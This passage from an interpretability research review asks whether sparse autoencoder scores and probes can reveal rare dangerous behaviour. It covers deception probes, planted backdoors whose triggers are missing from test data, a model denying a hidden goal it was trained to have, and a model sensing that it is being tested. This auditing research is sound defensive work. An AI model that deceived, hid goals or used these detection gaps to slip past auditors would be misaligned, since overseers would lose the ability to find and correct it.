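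Such results suggest that SAEs lose useful information, but they don't prove it. A probe limited to a few features could also do worse because the SAE has split one concept into dozens of features. A second probe trained on the full reconstruction would help separate these explanations, since that probe could combine all the features. If it also did worse, the missing information would probably be in the reconstruction error.

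Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a case where the explained part contained most of what mattered. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively about whether each was true, and used a probe that distinguished true statements from false ones very accurately. Then they removed either the probe's whole direction or 16 of the SAE's 16,384 features, and counted how often the model's answer changed:

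| What the researchers removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18% |
| 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score | 18% |
| 16 features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's output | 12% |
| 16 features best aligned with the probe's direction | 6–7% |
| 16 random features | Under 1% |

Removing 16 well-chosen features had about as much effect on the answers as removing the whole direction, although the SAE's normalized reconstruction error was 21%. If the direction's influence had come mainly from the reconstruction error, removing features would have had little effect. But removing a feature also removes whatever part of it lies outside the probe's direction, so the 18% in the second row might not come from exactly the same mechanism.

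The table also shows that size predicts importance poorly. The 16 features best aligned with the probe made up 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the features in the third row, but removing the probe-aligned features changed about half as many answers. An auditor who chose features by their alignment with a probe would have concentrated on less important ones.

In one test on 800 statements, removing the features in the third row changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true". The model became more likely to answer "false" whether or not that was correct, so Tiwari and colleagues had not found features that turn deception on or off.

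A backdoor would make a more direct test, because researchers could plant one and know what to look for. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares how well different SAE designs help detect planted backdoors, and notes that SAEs could identify the relevant features if these exist as coherent directions. A simpler experiment would be to splice in an SAE and check whether the trigger still works. If it didn't, that would suggest that the backdoor depends on something in the remainder. But the jailbreak results suggest that a fragile behavior may fail after almost any disturbance, so researchers would also need to test other errors of the same size that follow the pattern of real activations. Nobody seems to have published this experiment yet.

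### Dangerous behavior that is easy to detect

The remainder would matter less if dangerous behavior usually left a strong signal that auditors could find without an SAE. There is good evidence for this in some cases. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which probes detected strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model, with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.999. AUC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen deceptive response than to a randomly chosen honest one, and guessing scores 0.5. The paper also cites evidence that different misaligned models tend to represent deception in similar ways.

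*Telling FIBS* (2026) tests probes on eight models trained to have various hidden behaviors. The probes had learned only from falsehoods about material in the prompt, but they also detected models' false answers about themselves, with a median AUC of about 0.91. A measure based on the model's own report of whether it had been truthful did equally well, so an auditor might not have needed a probe in these cases.

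These probes use the whole activation, including the part an SAE would leave out, so their success doesn't show that an SAE would have captured the same signal. For example, one kind of SAE represented the refusal direction badly, even though that direction is a strong signal. The probes' success does show that an auditor may be able to detect a particular danger without explaining most of the activation.

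Probes also have blind spots. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* explains that a lie detector relies on a conflict between what the model represents as true and what it says. A model that sincerely believed its harmful actions were right would have no such conflict.

*Telling FIBS* describes a related failure. One model denied having a hidden goal that researchers had trained into it, and the probe didn't classify the denials as lies. Further tests suggested that the probe was working properly and that the model didn't necessarily believe it had the goal in that context. The probe detected the denials with an AUC of 0.93 once the prompt included an example of the hidden behavior, which an auditor would have had to find first.

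## Whether weighted and worst-case measures catch what averages miss

Researchers have tried to catch what averages miss by changing how they train SAEs and by looking for the worst case. Most of these methods improve what they were designed to improve, but that doesn't always help an auditor.

### Training on the model's predictions

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to preserve the model's predictions instead of minimizing squared error. They inserted each SAE into GPT-2 small, kept the language model's weights fixed, and trained the SAE to reduce the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without it. They also applied the usual penalty on active features.

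With the same number of active features, these end-to-end SAEs raised the loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. To keep the rise in loss to about 0.145, an end-to-end SAE needed 28 active features per token, compared with 69 for an ordinary SAE.

But the activations in later layers were much further from the originals, so the spliced model may have reached similar predictions through different computations. End-to-end SAEs trained from different random starting points also learned quite different features. To reduce these problems, Braun and colleagues added a penalty for errors in the later layers' activations. The resulting SAE needed 37 active features for a slightly smaller rise in loss. Its late-layer errors were about the same as an ordinary SAE's, and its features were similar across training runs.

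In this work, a feature is important if it helps explain the model's behavior on the training text. As with loss recovered, a behavior that never occurs in that text gets no weight, and a rare one gets very little. End-to-end training can also drop information that an ordinary SAE keeps. Braun and colleagues found a direction with little effect on predictions that the ordinary SAE represented faithfully and the SAE with the added penalty did not. Dropping this direction saves space, but an auditor might want to know about it. For example, a model might represent that it is being tested long before this affects its output.

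Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, got most of the same benefit with far less computing by training SAEs in the ordinary way and adding KL divergence to the objective only for the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the rise in loss by 20% to 50%. Small adjustments to the language model or a simple extra layer after the SAE also helped, but combining these methods gave little further improvement. A very simple correction to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of the gain.

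Karvonen concludes that ordinary SAEs share an easily corrected source of error. This supports Nanda's objection that some of the lost performance comes from clumsy replacement rather than missing understanding. It also means a much better loss score may reflect very little new knowledge about the model.

Results on practical tests were mixed. SAEs trained end to end from the start had similar losses to the others but did worse on several tests, including changing one fact without disturbing related ones. A short period of end-to-end training made an older SAE design better at recognizing concepts and editing facts but worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier. It made TopK SAEs better at removing the cue but worse at editing facts. Karvonen points out that these tests favor neatly separated features, so an end-to-end SAE could represent a messy model more faithfully and still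 score lower.

Whether an auditor measures squared error or error in the model's predictions matters less when SAEs differ only in size. Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active features fixed, the two kinds of error fell together along a smooth curve as SAEs grew. The two measures probably disagree mainly when the SAEs being compared have different designs or training objectives.

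### Choosing features by their effect

*Features that Make a Difference* changes how an SAE chooses its active features but keeps squared error as the training objective. A TopK SAE normally keeps the strongest features. The new version ranks them by

score = strength × (1 + *β* × |direction · gradient|)

The product of a feature's direction with the loss's gradient estimates how much that feature affects the loss. The researchers set *β*, the weight on this product, to 100,000. Suppose one feature has a strength of 2 and a product of 0.001, and another has a strength of 0.5 and a product of 0.01. The first scores 2 × (1 + 100,000 × 0.001) = 202 and the second scores 0.5 × (1 + 100,000 × 0.01), or about 500, so the weaker feature ranks higher.

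In GPT-2 small, these SAEs did slightly less damage to predictions than TopK SAEs. With 32 active features per token, 34% of their features were permanently inactive, compared with 43% for TopK. When the researchers added a feature's direction to the model's activations, the words associated with that feature gained over five times as much probability on average as they did with TopK. The average was higher mainly because fewer features had no effect, while the most influential features were about as strong as TopK's.

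That would help an auditor who investigates features by switching them on. But if a feature is absent from a text, its strength and score are both zero, however large *β* is. The method therefore can't flag a feature that activates only on a trigger missing from the texts.

### Concentrating on a subject

Another approach is to compute the score on text where the rare behavior is more common. In the earlier example, missing a behavior on one token in a million lowered an SAE's loss recovered by 0.00005 percentage points. If the behavior affects one token in a thousand in text on a particular subject, the score on that text drops by 0.05 percentage points, which is still small but a thousand times larger.

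Muhamed and colleagues did this with the physics and toxic-language SAEs described earlier. For the physics SAEs, they listed the ten tokens that each feature promotes most strongly, then checked how many tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The SAE trained on retrieved physics text covered many more of the rare tokens than one given further training on general text. A tilted average, which emphasizes the largest errors, increased coverage of rare tokens further. This is only indirect evidence, since a feature can promote a technical term without being active every time the model uses the concept.

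They also compared an SAE trained with tilting to one trained ordinarily, both on a tiny model that writes children's stories. Tilting reduced the largest error and the errors on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. An auditor who chose between the two SAEs by variance explained would therefore have picked the one with larger errors on rare tokens.

The most concrete result involved a classifier that used a small language model's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so it learned to rely on gender. Muhamed and colleagues looked for SAE features that carried gender information and removed them from the classifier's input. They then tested it on equal numbers of men and women from both professions:

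| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Gender features removed, general SAE | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Gender features removed, specialized SAE | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| General SAE, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Specialized SAE, then retrained | 93.4% | 89.5% |

Before the researchers retrained the classifier, the specialized SAE improved overall accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and worst-group accuracy by 12.5, so an average alone would have missed most of the benefit. After retraining, the advantage nearly disappeared. This SAE used the ordinary objective, so the gain came from the choice of text rather than from tilting. The researchers already knew that gender was the problem and used gender labels to decide which features to remove.

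Specialization mattered more when the SAE was missing features. When the researchers cut the general SAE to an eighth of its size, accuracy for the worst group was only 57.1%, even after retraining. With further training on relevant text, the small SAE reached 88.5%. General SAEs for large models probably lack many features too, so specialized training might help them more than the full-sized SAE's results suggest.

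O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on one layer of two Gemma 2 models, using only medical text (195,000 examples, mostly exam questions). These SAEs had the same design as Gemma Scope's general SAEs but explained about 15% to 20% more variance and recovered more of the loss. Their features included ones for infectious mononucleosis and femur fractures, while a general SAE's features on medical text included some for words such as "often" and "get".

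The remaining error was smaller, and a linear formula could predict less of it from the original activation. By Engels and colleagues' reasoning, this suggests that the medical SAEs had fewer missing features. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a subject requires. Their scores don't establish that, because they are still averages and could hide the absence of a rare medical feature. A medical SAE also reveals little about what the model does outside medicine.

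### What reweighting can and can't recover

Cui and colleagues asked when an SAE would recover a model's true features exactly. Their proofs use a simplified setting in which activations are sums of true features, the features occur independently and equally often, and the SAE uses the same directions to read activations and to rebuild them. They also assume that any overlapping features do so in opposing directions. They prove that the SAE then recovers every feature if the features are so rare that two are almost never active at once. Otherwise it can shrink some features or miss them entirely.

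In one of their examples, two features share a single entry of the activation but push it in opposite directions. The first has a strength of 1.0 and the second 0.8, so the entry is 0.2. The SAE assigns a strength of 0.2 to the first feature and zero to the second. It still reconstructs the entry perfectly, so variance explained is 100%. Reweighting the errors can't help here, because the error is already zero. An auditor may not need to worry about this case, though, because later layers that read only this activation also receive 0.2, and they compute the same result as if the first feature had a strength of 0.2 and the second were absent.

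Cui and colleagues prove that, where there is an error, the right weights can bring the SAE's objective closer to recovering the true features. Nobody can directly observe how many features an entry mixes in a real model, so they used variance as a stand-in, assuming that entries with higher variance mix fewer features and should get more weight. For artificial data, they multiplied each entry's error by its variance before squaring. If one entry has ten times the variance of another and the same fraction of each entry's variance is left unexplained, the first adds ten times as much to the loss under ordinary training and a thousand times as much under this rule.

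On the small model Pythia-160M, a similar weighting raised features' average score on an automated test of understandability from about 76% to 80%. For an audit, this weighting could be counterproductive, because a rare feature adds little to the variance and a rule that favors high variance may give it even less weight than before. Lamsiyah and colleagues also note that the theory's idealized assumptions limit how far it applies to language models.

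### Testing circuits on their worst inputs

All of these methods still average over some set of tokens, apart from a tilted average with an extreme tilt. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked at individual failures instead. They tested three published circuits, each meant to explain how a model does one narrow task. For each input, they ran the full model, then ran it again with the activations outside the circuit replaced by those from another input. They measured the KL divergence between the two outputs and examined the inputs where it was largest.

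The circuits failed on some inputs in ways that the averages did not show. The researchers suggest that people could study these failures to repair a circuit, or automated methods could use them when searching for one.

This test needs no weights, but it needs a set of inputs, and the true worst case may lie outside that set. A large divergence can also come from an unlucky choice of replacement activations. Even when it shows that the explanation is wrong about an input, it doesn't show that the model did anything bad.

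One of the three circuits, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), explains how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers compared it with a naive circuit that matched the model's average performance about equally well. They removed the same parts from the model and from each circuit, then checked whether performance changed in the same way. When they chose the parts at random, or removed whole groups with similar roles, the naive circuit did clearly worse. But when they searched for the most damaging choice, both circuits failed badly. A worst-case score can therefore show that two explanations are incomplete without showing which is better.

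The circuit also helped the researchers find mistakes by the model. Because it suggested that the model looks for a repeated name, they tried repeating names in misleading ways and produced sentences that made the model answer wrongly. They acknowledge that anyone could have found such simple examples without the circuit, given enough effort, and that they didn't fully understand why all of them worked. Still, this is a small example of how a partial explanation can reveal behavior that ordinary test sentences would not have shown.

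### Choosing the worst parts to remove

Bushnaq and colleagues apply the idea of a worst case to the explanation itself. Their method, described earlier, splits a small model's weights into roughly 10,000 pieces. A second network estimates how much each piece matters for a given token, on a scale from 0 to 1. This estimate limits how far the researchers may turn the piece down, from any amount at 0 to not at all at 1.

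If the estimates are right, no permitted combination should change the output much. This is a stricter test than removing all the unneeded pieces at once. Suppose one piece raises an output by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both could seem unnecessary, but removing either one alone changes it by 3.

The researchers can't test every combination, so they use two kinds of sample during training. In one, they turn the pieces down by random amounts. In the other, they start from some combination, calculate how changing each amount would affect the output error, and adjust the amounts in small steps that increase the error. They train the pieces and the estimates to withstand both.

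In the final test, the damage depended greatly on how long this search continued:

| Steps in the search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Zeroing all the model's weight matrices gives a divergence of about 67, while removing random amounts raised the loss by only 0.13. The explanation that looks reasonable under random removal is therefore very wrong in the worst case. The researchers describe it as "clearly not at all robust" to 160 steps or more. The search had to use one shared pattern for all 128 texts in the batch, so searching separately for each text might have done even more damage.

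This can happen even if the method missed no important mechanism. Thousands of pieces with tiny effects may normally cancel, like the small terms that make proofs difficult, and removing only those that push in one direction would then do a lot of damage. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, and leave open how much robustness an explanation should have.

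For an auditor, the bigger limitation is that the method searches over which pieces to remove but not over inputs, which come from ordinary evaluation data. If a backdoor's trigger isn't in that data, the pieces that implement the backdoor may be unneeded on every token, and removing them will cause no error. The method does have an advantage over an SAE here, because its pieces and an explicit leftover term always add up to the model's actual weights. A backdoor therefore has to be somewhere among them even if nothing in the data activates it, though the auditor would still have to recognize it.

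Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their method with transcoders trained on several objectives. Each transcoder did well on the objective it was trained on but worse on others, while the new method was more consistent. This is evidence that an interpretation can become too closely fitted to the measure researchers use to train it.

### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

An auditor may care more about how often the model will do something specific than about coverage. If the model does it once in ten million inputs, testing a million random inputs will probably not reveal it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate such a probability for small models.

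One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the output more likely and then corrects for how much the search favored them. Suppose the search makes the relevant inputs a million times more common, and 100 of 1,000 samples then produce the output. Dividing that 10% by a million gives an estimate of one in ten million. The other approach fits a smooth distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs and calculates how often activations drawn from it would produce the output. This doesn't require finding an input that produces the output.

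Importance sampling was more accurate on average than the methods based on activations. In one set of results, its two versions had average errors of 2.2 and 3.3, compared with 3.8 and 5.8 for the two activation-based methods. Always guessing the same probability gave an error of 6.5.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often gives an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs because its search finds no input that produces them. An auditor could easily mistake a zero estimate for evidence of safety. The method also needs the exact probability of each input, which someone auditing a public chatbot wouldn't have.

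Methods based on activations tend to make the opposite mistake and overestimate the probability of rare events, because they treat parts of the activation as independent when they aren't. Suppose two features are each active on one input in a thousand but never on the same one. If the output requires both, its true probability is zero, but assuming independence gives one in a million. Such a false alarm wastes an auditor's time, but it is less dangerous than an estimate of zero for an output that can occur.

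The 2026 paper also breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one input in ten reaches the first level of a warning score, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, then six levels are enough to estimate a probability of one in a million without waiting for such a rare event to occur. This works only if the score rises gradually as inputs get closer to triggering the behavior.

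### Forecasting from a test to deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) predicted what a model would do across many more queries than they had tested. For each test query, they calculated the probability that the model would produce a specified output, even if it never did so in the test. They then used the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest probabilities in a larger set of queries.

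As a simplified example, suppose the highest probability that the model produces the output on any one query is about one in a billion among 100 queries, one in ten million among 1,000, and one in 100,000 among 10,000. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the highest probability grows a hundredfold. If that continues, a million queries will include one on which the model produces the output a tenth of the time.

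The forecasts were effective for specific harmful outputs, including when they predicted how often queries would exceed a chosen threshold that none had exceeded in the test. They depended heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. A log-normal curve moderately underestimated the highest probabilities, which led to extreme underestimates of how often queries would exceed the threshold.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly estimates the risk of each query and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to predict the worst one in a larger set. If a fraction *q* of queries exceeds the threshold and the queries are independent, then

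chance of at least one such query among *n* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is one in 100,000, a test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including such a query, while a deployment with a million queries is almost certain to include one.

These forecasts address the auditor's question more directly than variance explained does. But they assume that deployment queries resemble the test queries and that risk rises smoothly from ordinary queries to the worst ones. A backdoor could violate both assumptions. If the model's chance of writing malicious code is practically zero without the trigger and 99% with it, the queries without the trigger may show no upward trend to extrapolate.

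### Whether these methods have uncovered a danger

No method in this section has been able to do without some choice by the researchers about where to look:

| Method | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|
| SAEs trained on predictions or gradients | Text in which the behavior affects the model's predictions |
| Specialized SAEs | Examples of the subject |
| Reweighted recovery | A way to estimate which entries mix many features |
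| Circuits tested on their worst inputs | A task, a proposed circuit and a set of inputs |
| Worst-case removal of weights | Text in which the relevant pieces do something |
| Estimates of rare outputs | The output and the kinds of input to expect |

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues come closest to revealing a danger that an average had hidden, since they predicted harmful outputs too rare to appear in a test. But the researchers had specified those outputs, and the forecasts improved on an ordinary behavioral test, not on a score for an interpretation. In the biography experiment, results for one group improved greatly while the average changed little, but researchers had deliberately given the classifier a known bias.

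None of these experiments found an unsuspected dangerous behavior in a model whose interpretation had a high variance explained or loss recovered, and none compared how well auditors do with ordinary and weighted SAEs. Researchers could plant different hidden behaviors in several models, train both kinds of SAE on each model without using knowledge of the behavior, and give the SAEs to auditors who don't know what to look for. Anthropic's search for a hidden motive in Claude Haiku 3.5 already includes most of what this experiment needs. If auditors found more of the behaviors with the weighted SAEs, that would be much better evidence for weighting than another improvement in a score.
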